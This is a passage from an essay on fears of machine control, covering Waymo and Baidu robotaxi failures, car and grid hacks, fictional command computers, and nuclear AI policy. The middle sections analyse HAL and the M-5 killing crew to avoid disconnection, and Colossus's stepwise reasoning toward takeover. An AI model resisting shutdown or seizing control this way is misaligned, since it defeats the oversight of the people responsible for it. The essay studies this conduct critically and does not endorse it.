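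Commentators drew opposite conclusions about Deep Blue. The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his Weekly Standard essay "Be Afraid". He was most struck by the second game, in which calculation alone had produced moves that looked like human judgement. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in the New York Times that Deep Blue did think, in a limited way. He wrote that denying this was like saying that aeroplanes don't fly because they don't flap their wings. Others replied that Deep Blue was just a very fast calculator.

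Whether Deep Blue was thinking has little to do with whether anyone should have feared it. A machine in charge of missiles would be dangerous whether or not it could think, but Deep Blue could only move chess pieces. Its victory was strong evidence that a machine could outplay any human at a sharply defined task, but almost no evidence about tasks without a clear score. Kasparov's reaction shows how easily people read too much into a machine's play. His team took a puzzling move near the end of the first game for a sign of very deep calculation, but Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that it came from a bug.

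### From the chessboard to the battlefield

Chess players can see the whole board, but generals cannot see all of the enemy's forces, and the enemy tries to deceive them. This was long a good reason to doubt that success at chess meant anything for war, but later programs have weakened it considerably. In January 2017, Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands without seeing their cards. It mixed bluffs with honest bets in proportions that gave its opponents little to exploit. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank at *StarCraft II*, a computer war game in which players see only the areas around their own units and buildings. Meta's Cicero combined planning with a language model to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of private negotiations and broken promises. In 2022, it finished in the top tenth of players who had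 taken part in more than one game of an online league. Researchers have since had language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

It is no longer sensible to argue that computers cannot handle bluff or hidden forces, but a narrower objection remains. A poker player does not know which cards the others hold but knows they come from a pack of 52. Armies, however, sometimes face a weapon, an ally or a tactic they had not imagined, and a program cannot assign a probability to something its designers left out of the game.

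Dubarle's objection about changing rules has lasted better. The rules of poker and *StarCraft II* stay fixed while a program trains, whereas each side in a war tries to make the other's experience out of date. A program can also practice real chess by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in about 44 million games. A simulated war is only a model of a war. If the model is wrong about how frightened civilians or cornered leaders behave, millions of repetitions will reinforce the same mistake in the machine.

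War also has no agreed score. Chess players all accept that checkmate ends the game, but allies in a war may disagree about whether they are fighting for territory, a government's survival or a tolerable peace. Officials who want a machine to rank plans have to decide numerically how much each goal counts, or leave that decision to a programmer by default. US strategists wanted such a score in Vietnam, a "victory index", but the intelligence officials who had to produce it could not.

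Other parts of the comparison do carry over. Search is useful wherever people can list the options and estimate the results, as they often can when they route supplies or assign interceptors to incoming missiles. Speed carries over too, and Wiener saw why it matters. Working brakes don't help a driver who notices the wall only after hitting it. An officer with the authority to stop an attack likewise needs enough time to learn that something is wrong, so a human in the loop who has two seconds to approve a plan offers much less protection than one who has an hour.

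Like chess programs, war programs ignore whatever their score leaves out, and this is the most direct parallel between them. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot by five fights to none. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which it would not have in real combat. The program also relied on firing head-on at very close range. Air Force training rules forbid this because the aircraft could collide, but the contest did not apply them to the programs, since a simulated collision destroys no aircraft and harms no one. Anyone training such a program for a real aircraft would first have to decide how many points to deduct for losing the plane, and how many more if a pilot was aboard.

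## Cars, power grids and other everyday systems

Machines that steer cars, distribute electricity and connect emergency calls already control things people need. In three works, from 1909, 1986 and 2023, such machines break down, rebel or come under hostile control.

### Three stories about everyday machines

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. The Machine fails because it wears out and no one alive understands all of it, not because it rebels or anyone attacks it. The music develops a gasping noise, the bath water begins to stink, and one night the beds fail to appear. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints, and they get used to most faults before the next one arrives. Eventually the Committee admits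 that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. Of the four fears, the story is closest to error, because people go on trusting a system that no longer works, but Forster's main subject is dependence. By the time the Machine fails, its users have given up the respirators they would need to go outside.

In *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), written and directed by Stephen King, lorries, lawnmowers, vending machines and an electric knife start killing people when the Earth passes through a comet's tail. Lorries surround a truck stop, and one sounds its horn in Morse code to demand that the people inside pump diesel. King gives no technical explanation. An electric knife and a lorry share no program that could fail in both, so he needs the comet as a cause. A closing text adds an alien spacecraft hidden in the comet's tail. During filming, a lawnmower threw a splinter of wood into the eye of the cinematographer,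 Armando Nannuzzi, who lost the eye. According to a camera assistant, Nannuzzi had asked King to remove the blades and King had refused.

Sam Esmail's Netflix film *Leave the World Behind* (2023) is about the misuse of technology by unknown attackers, who cut off phones, television and the internet on the American east coast. A family tries to drive away and finds the road full of crashed self-driving Teslas, with more arriving at full speed. Mediaite's *Netflix Teases Movie With Rogue Teslas Nearly Killing Julia Roberts’ Character* describes the camera zooming in on a placard that advertises one car's "Full Self-Driving Capability". Esmail added the scene, which isn't in the Rumaan Alam novel he based the film on. In Netflix Tudum's *Leave the World Behind Ending Explained* (2023), he said he tried to take things people had never considered a threat and turn them against the characters.

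### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many units at once because they share a part or program. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the cars fail independently, about one breaks down each day. If they all share a program that fails at the same rate, they all run on 999 days out of 1,000 and all stop on the remaining day.

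| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakdowns per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no breakdown | About 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Ten or more cars on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 1,000 days |
| All 1,000 cars on one day | Effectively never | About once in 1,000 days |

A city with ten tow trucks could handle the first fleet but not the second, even though the average is the same for both.

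Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since a flat tyre stops one car and a software fault may stop them all. If a tenth of each car's breakdowns came from the shared program, the whole fleet would stop about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. A company could easily run its cars for a decade without discovering the problem.

The clearest real example of a computer failure disrupting daily life came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, and computers that loaded it crashed, often again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than one percent of all Windows computers. But airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres used the same product, so many essential services failed at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the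 update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

This was an ordinary programming mistake, with no attacker or machine intelligence involved. It is also the closest real event to the collapse Forster described, with the important difference that many people still knew how to repair the machines.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark (Fortune, 2025). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). It had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may still request confirmation from a remote employee that its choice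 is safe (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages, according to a city supervisor at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some reports said that more than 1,500 separate cars had stopped, but if Jacobs is right about the size of the fleet, many cars must have stopped more than once. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire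 that had started the blackout.

The cars in this failure all relied on the same team of people. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute, so the team can answer 70 a minute. If every car sends one request an hour, 50 arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If 800 cars in a blackout each send one every five minutes, those cars alone send 160 a minute, and the queue grows by at least 90 every minute. These request rates are invented, but they show how a team large enough for an ordinary day can fall far behind within minutes. Waymo's phone line for emergency services failed in the same way, and a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

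Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that the company treated each car as independent when it needed to manage them as one system. He also pointed out that if the blackout had brought down wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help.

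Something similar may have happened in China three months later. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out. Others stayed inside because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* mentions local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours.

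iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) blames a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule telling each car to stop where it was. It gives no source for this, and by September Baidu had still not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu's cars had by then returned to a few outer districts. Chinese regulators evidently take the problem seriously, because iFeng also describes a draft national standard that requires a car to cope by itself when communications or remote help fail.

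A door that opens by hand is a simple protection against common-mode failure, because the fault that disables the other systems doesn't affect it. Forster gave his heroine such a door. It hangs on "a simple hinge of its own" and still opens after the Machine's communications have failed, although she shuts it again when she sees the panic outside.

Waymo updated its whole fleet after the blackout so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a major advantage of a shared program, since nobody can correct every human driver in a city overnight. But one update cannot prepare the cars for everything. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian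 summary of a Fast Company investigation, the San Francisco mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions and fail in unusual ones.

### Attacks on cars and power grids

Hostile people can also exploit a shared fault, as in Esmail's film. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had agreed to the experiment, was driving it on a motorway. The researchers switched on the wipers and radio, then cut the power to the wheels. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. The size of the recall matters more than the experiment because it shows how many vehicles the company thought might have the same weakness.

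The researchers did not attack 1.4 million vehicles, though, and Miller said two years later that no criminal had yet hacked a car on the road. To cause Esmail's pile-up, attackers would have to control a whole fleet at once. The Mary Sue's *Tesla scene in Leave the World Behind* notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended his cars after the film came out, but had earlier admitted that a fleet-wide hack was a concern. He once imagined someone sending every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island. Esmail's scene therefore extrapolates from a real weakness to an attack that has not happened.

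Attacks on power grids have gone further. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely because they could still go to the substations and work the switches by hand. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many people immediately suspected another attack, but the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of one and blamed a chain of excessive voltages. Forster's characters make the same mistake when their beds fail to arrive, and cry that "some one is meddling with the Machine". People in a blackout cannot easily tell sabotage from a breakdown, and WarGames, whose hero is a teenage hacker, had given audiences another reason to suspect an intruder.

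### Crash rates and their limits

Waymo's cars sometimes stall, but the evidence that they are safer than human drivers is fairly strong, although most of it comes from Waymo. In 2024, its researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and their colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their result as an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55 percent lower rate of police-recorded crashes. In 2025, the researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

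According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the team built the human baseline for the 2024 comparison from police databases, which they corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The correction for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate, so if it is too large, it makes Waymo look safer by comparison than it is. A separate comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re uses insurance claims instead of police records. In that comparison, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

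More recently, at the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo claimed that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. Deaths are harder to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two fatal crashes in the 170.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel by December 2025. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, so even a record with no fatal crashes would be weak evidence that the cars are safer. The national rate also includes crashes on fast rural roads, which robotaxis rarely use.

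Simple comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers can be misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the first figure includes near misses and software oddities that no human driver would report to the police, and the paper divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

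Critics mostly object to what the crash figures leave out. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*, accepts that self-driving cars may be safer than human drivers but says they fail in entirely new ways. A car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes hasn't crashed, so the delay doesn't appear in Waymo's crash figures. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told Fast Company that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

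Weather also affects the comparison. Waymo suspends its service in bad storms, while many people still have to drive home, so a human baseline that includes storms covers some miles that robotaxis avoid. An average over past miles also describes only the software that drove them, and if the next update contains a serious fault, every car may receive it.

### Why people attack robotaxis

In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Its members complained that the cars blocked buses and fire engines and filmed everyone in the street.

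People who burn robotaxis have mostly not explained why. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and someone threw a firework inside, which set the car on fire. Observers linked the attack to safety concerns, because a Waymo had hit a cyclist four days earlier and a car from its rival Cruise had dragged a pedestrian the previous October. But the crowd was already celebrating with fireworks and may have had no particular motive.

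In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and some painted slogans against the immigration agency on them. Commentators suggested surveillance as a motive, since police had already obtained footage from Waymo's cameras in another case. Waymo did not think protesters had singled out its cars. The cars were convenient targets because they were expensive and stationary and had no driver who could get hurt.

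Fear for jobs appears more clearly at public meetings. Local unions and Uber and Lyft drivers rallied outside City Hall before the hearing in March 2026. One driver, Hector Castellanos, told Axios that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5 percent of the state's ride-hailing vehicles (*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Cave and Dihal would call this fear obsolescence. The complaints about cameras concern misuse, those about blocked fire engines concern error, and almost none of the opposition concerns a revolt by machines.

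### Vehicles with aims of their own

Smith speculated that remote operators may have sent suggestions during the blackout that the cars' own safety checks rejected. This sounds a little like revolt, and he compared it to the line "I'm sorry, Dave", with which the computer HAL refuses an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, doesn't require the cars to have rejected anything. But even if Smith was right, the cars would have been applying rules that Waymo gave them. The problem would lie in how engineers delegated authority, since they have to decide in advance whether a car or a remote operator has the final say when they disagree.

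There is no good evidence that any vehicle has wanted something for itself. When San Francisco's mayor demanded that Waymo stop service during the blackout, the company did, and its cars returned to their depots. A robotaxi plans a journey of a few minutes, so the argument that a machine might resist being switched off applies better to systems with longer tasks, such as the AI agents that entered outside computers in July 2026.

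King therefore has the weakest case of the three. Esmail is right that attackers could exploit a fault shared by many cars, though nobody has yet turned a fleet into weapons. Forster had never seen an electronic computer, but he came closest to what happened in San Francisco, where the workers responsible for getting the machines moving again could not keep up with the calls.

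## Fictional computers given command, 1962 to 1970

Forster, King and Esmail imagined the failure of machines that run everyday life. In five well-known works from 1962 to 1970, machines control bombers, missiles and ships instead. In all five, the disaster depends less on the machine's intelligence than on what authority people gave it and whether they kept a way to take it back.

### Fail-Safe and Dr. Strangelove

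*Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, is set in 1967. US radar picks up an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and bombers fly towards their "fail-safe" points, which they may not pass without an order to attack. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, and most of the bombers turn back. But a condenser, a small electrical part, has blown in a machine at the bombers' headquarters in Omaha. As Time magazine explained in a hostile article on the book, the fault makes a box in one squadron commander's cockpit show an attack code. The code matches the secret packets that the pilots carry, so the squadron heads for Moscow.

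Headquarters tries to cancel the false signal, but Soviet jamming blocks the radio at first. When the crews later hear the recall, they ignore it because their orders warn that an enemy could imitate a familiar voice. In Sidney Lumet's 1964 film, the squadron commander refuses to believe either the president or his own wife. After Moscow is destroyed, the president has New York destroyed to prove that the attack was an accident.

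Burdick and Wheeler express the fear of error. The condenser starts the disaster, but the rule against recall makes it irreversible. The rule is reasonable, because if a crew turned back whenever a voice on the radio told it to, an enemy could stop a real attack by impersonating a commander.

In Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a general rather than a faulty signal sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. General Jack D. Ripper believes that Communists are poisoning Americans through fluoridated water, and he orders the attack under a plan that lets a lower commander retaliate if an attack has destroyed Washington. The bombers' radios then accept only messages with a three-letter prefix that Ripper has chosen. A British officer works out the prefix, and headquarters recalls every bomber except one, whose radio a Soviet missile has damaged.

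A single bomber ends the world, instead of destroying one target as it normally would, because the Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine, a set of buried bombs that explode automatically if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm them. The Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, complains that a deterrent is pointless if nobody knows about it.

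Ripper misuses the bombers he commands to start a war that his government doesn't want. The Doomsday Machine follows its instructions literally. Its builders programmed it to retaliate against any attack, and it does, even though the attack comes from a single aircraft that the American government has been helping the Soviets try to shoot down.

### HAL and the M-5

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation. HAL predicts that a part of the antenna will fail, but the astronauts test the part and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth contradicts HAL. The two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL inside a sealed pod, but HAL reads their lips. It kills four of the five crew members before the survivor, David Bowman, shuts it down.

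HAL first makes an error, then revolts against the crew. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* explains that HAL kills because engineers built it above all to complete the mission, and it concludes that the crew threatens both the mission and itself. Clarke's novel of the same year gives a more specific cause, which the film only hints at. HAL's makers designed it to report information truthfully, then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. If Clarke is right, HAL broke down while trying to follow two incompatible instructions, which adds the fear of a computer that obeys too literally to the fears of error and revolt.

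In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (also 1968), Richard Daystrom invents the M-5, a computer meant to run starships so that people no longer have to die in space. The M-5 handles its first drill well. Then it destroys an unmanned freighter that poses no threat, and a crewman dies when the engineers try to cut off its power. In a war game against four other ships, it fires at full strength and kills everyone aboard one of them.

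The episode combines error with revolt. The M-5 treats an exercise as a real attack and defends itself against disconnection. When Captain Kirk asks why, it answers that it must survive to protect people. This is a better reason than the overwork and resentment in "Robots", because it follows from the machine's task. The ending is much less convincing. Kirk tells the M-5 that it has committed murder, and it shuts itself down out of guilt, which it can feel only because Daystrom copied his own mind into it. Kirk's ship is then defenceless and survives because the commander of the other ships guesses that something has changed and holds his fire.

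### Colossus

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. In the story, the United States builds a computer to prevent nuclear war and gives it control of the country's whole arsenal. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on and seals it behind a barrier of radiation. According to *Colossus*, an essay on the film hosted by the University of Southern California, the handover is irrevocable.

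Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The two machines start with simple arithmetic, work up through calculus and develop a language that no human understands. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments restore the link. The essay says that Colossus then destroys Guardian, while Science Fiction Filmsite says the two take control together. The second version is closer to the film, in which they merge into one system that announces its rule over the world.

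Unlike HAL, Colossus never malfunctions. Its takeover follows from its task in three steps:

1. Its makers tell it to prevent war.
2. Wars happen because people can order them, so the surest way to prevent war is to take that power away from people.
3. Anyone who disconnects Colossus or disarms its missiles could make war possible again, so it has to stop them.

In the first two steps, Colossus obeys literally. People wanted both peace and freedom but, as in the war games Wiener described, they asked the machine for only part of what they wanted. In the third step, Colossus revolts. When Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disable the warheads, it explodes two missiles in their silos, which it regards as protecting the peace. In its closing broadcast, it reminds the world why people built it and declares that it "will not permit war".

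The argument has gaps. A machine would need to understand people very well to reach step two, and would need unusual authority to act on it. An order to prevent war also doesn't always lead to a takeover. Forbin could have told Colossus to accept correction and to prevent war only by means the president had approved. Colossus would then have had less reason to resist, though a machine clever enough to manipulate the president might still have found a way round the rule.

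The essay calls the film's premise implausible because both governments surrender control for good and the American president seems strangely calm about it. The president's calm is hard to believe, but giving up control permanently is less absurd, because nuclear strategy provides a reason to do it.

### Why a state might want automatic retaliation

A nuclear-armed state deters an attack by convincing its enemy that it would strike back. The enemy might doubt this for two reasons. A surprise attack could kill the state's leaders before they give an order, and leaders who survived might not retaliate, since doing so could no longer save their people. A machine that retaliates automatically removes both reasons for doubt. It deters best if nobody can switch it off, because otherwise the enemy can hope that somebody will.

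Suppose an attacker would gain 10 points from an unanswered strike and lose 90 points if the victim retaliated. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *r*, the attack has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*) − 90*r*, or 10 − 100*r*. This is positive when *r* is below 10 percent.

| | Actual chance of retaliation | Chance the attacker believes | Value the attacker expects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
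| No device | 5% | 5% | +5 | Attack, probably unanswered |
| Secret device | 100% | 5% | +5 | Attack, then retaliation |
| Announced device | 100% | 100% | −90 | No attack |

The secret device makes retaliation certain but cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it, so Dr. Strangelove's complaint is correct. Announcing the device might not be enough either, because the enemy could think it was a bluff, and a government that proved the device was real might have to reveal how to disable it.

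A doomsday machine can make war more likely even if everyone believes it works. If it halved the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would reduce the total risk of nuclear war only if it fired by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average, and nobody could test it for that long. The strategist Herman Kahn, whose work Kubrick had studied, described such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and rejected it mainly because nobody could control it.

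### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union later built a system resembling Kubrick's machine. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, went on duty in the mid-1980s, when Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could reach Moscow within minutes. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it.

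According to Yarynich, Perimeter was normally dormant until the military leadership activated it in a crisis. It then checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether its links to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

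The main dispute is whether Perimeter needed those officers to launch. Yarynich said it did, and that the Soviet leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Some other former Soviet officials described a system that could fire without anyone's approval. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot check how it works now or how much of it Russia has automated since.

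The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the United States much. Yarynich gave another reason for building it. A leader warned of incoming missiles may feel he must launch at once, before they kill him. If he trusts that others will retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. Unlike deterrence, this benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system. It makes Perimeter safer than the Doomsday Machine, provided the officers in the bunker really could refuse.

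The United States had the same problem and relied more on people to solve it. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a general airborne at all times, ready to command the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, claims in its introduction that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy in a surprise attack.

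### Hook's objection to Fail-Safe

In the introduction to their novel, Burdick and Wheeler called it "unfortunately, a 'true' story" and wrote that the laws of probability guaranteed such an accident sooner or later. According to Time, the book had sold 280,000 copies by the time Hollywood bought it for $500,000.

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, answered the novel *Fail-Safe* in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963), a 27-page booklet that grew out of a book review. His colleague Kenneth Stern summarised the first part of his two-part objection in an exchange of letters with the critic Robert Brustein. Both men understood Hook to be saying that the novel spread a false idea about American defence, because its accident could happen only without a safeguard that really existed.

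The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, called this safeguard positive control. A bomber that reached its fail-safe point had to turn back unless it received an order to continue, so crews whose radios failed would have gone home. Time adds that each pilot had to receive the order in a separate coded message, authenticated by people at several levels of command. The bombers also flew to separate points and arrived at different times, so one false signal would not have reached a whole squadron. The headquarters had no "fail-safe machine", and the cockpits had no box with a red light.

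Time called the novel "a complete reversal" of this principle, which is a slight overstatement, because Burdick and Wheeler's crews also need an order to attack and also check it. Burdick and Wheeler changed the effect of a broken part, which in the novel produces a valid order instead of silence. That is very unlikely to happen by chance. A code of six random letters, for example, has about 309 million possibilities, so a random burst of noise would almost never match the right one. The accident becomes plausible only if a machine already holds the correct code and a fault releases it, or if a person sends it by mistake.

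Hook also objected that the novel misled readers about policy. In his letter, Hook (1964) insisted that the novel had claimed to be "truth" and had greatly affected its readers. He feared that frightened voters would demand weaker defences and that the Soviet Union would then bargain harder over disarmament. Josephson, Pickard and colleagues, three readers at Columbia University, objected mainly to the rude tone of the quarrel. In a reply printed beneath their letter, Brustein quoted Hook's prediction and mocked it as "exaggerated causality based on an elastic if". He added that nobody except Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously.

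Brustein was right about the prediction, which depends on several uncertain events happening in turn, but wrong about the readers. *How Safe is Fail-Safe?*, a New Zealand newspaper review from July 1963, told people that the Strategic Air Command used the system and that the book explained it. Burdick himself said in an interview that he thought such an accident was inevitable under the conditions of the time.

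Hook also had a good case against that word. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 every year, the total chance is about 5 percent over 50 years and takes almost 700 years to reach 50 percent. The accident is practically certain in the very long run, but a government can learn little from this about the next decade. If safeguards keep improving, the accident is not certain even in the long run. For example, if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance always stays below 2 percent.

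A novel can get the mechanism wrong and still be right that officials were too confident, which is a better reply than Brustein's. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* cited a newspaper report from April 1962 that an electronic failure in the American warning system had set off a worldwide bomber alert. No attack followed, which supports Hook, but the failure still sent loaded bombers to the runways.

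Critics of *Dr. Strangelove* were equally confident. One expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies called its events "impossible on a dozen counts", and a former deputy defence secretary denied that anyone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president. *Time* had given its readers the same assurance. But documents the government released decades later show that President Eisenhower had allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. President Kennedy left these arrangements largely in place. They contradicted the official denials and resembled the plan that Ripper abuses, although they did not permit what he does, since he acts without any attack.

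Positive control was also only a procedure, so it protected against a broken radio much better than against a commander or crew determined to break the rules. In his 2014 article *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True*, Schlosser reports that American missiles and bombers did not get coded switches against unauthorised use until the early 1970s. Several sources told him that the launch code at every Minuteman missile site was 00000000, though the Air Force denies this.

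Hook was therefore right about the safeguard that *Fail-Safe* left out, but that did not mean the whole system was safe. Of the two films, the farce came closer to the system's real weakness. Hook (1962) had argued that the balance of terror might continue until the great powers agreed on controlled disarmament. That hope depended on a low risk of accidents and unauthorised attacks, which the public had no way to check.

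### Who may launch nuclear weapons today

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, apart from any secret arrangements for his death, and he needs no one else's consent. Officers confirm his identity and pass the order on, and crews carry it out. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Pentagon policy in 2026 still forbids removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

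On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The Lima agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty. It included no inspections, and Russia was not part of it.

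Congress may soon turn the American policy into law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that members of both parties had sought this ban since 2023. The draft omits a ban on the military using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

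The draft then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed in July by 50 to 46, with 60 votes needed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212, and staff began negotiating a compromise. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the final text could appear within days. It was not yet public whether the nuclear ban had survived. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

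If the ban becomes law, it would forbid an American Colossus or Doomsday Machine. It would not stop General Ripper, because he is human. It might not prevent the accident in *Fail-Safe* either, because the pilots make the final decision, based on a false signal.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, similarly considers the rule that a human must decide necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He wants them to report regularly on their use of AI, accept independent audits and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the rule into working safeguards.

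Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon uses AI mainly for intelligence, planning and office work, and that nuclear operations are not yet a priority. Kimball still worries about leaders who have very little time and a menu of responses drawn up by an algorithm. A president who picked from such a menu would satisfy the rule, even if the software had left out the option to wait.

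## WarGames and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983

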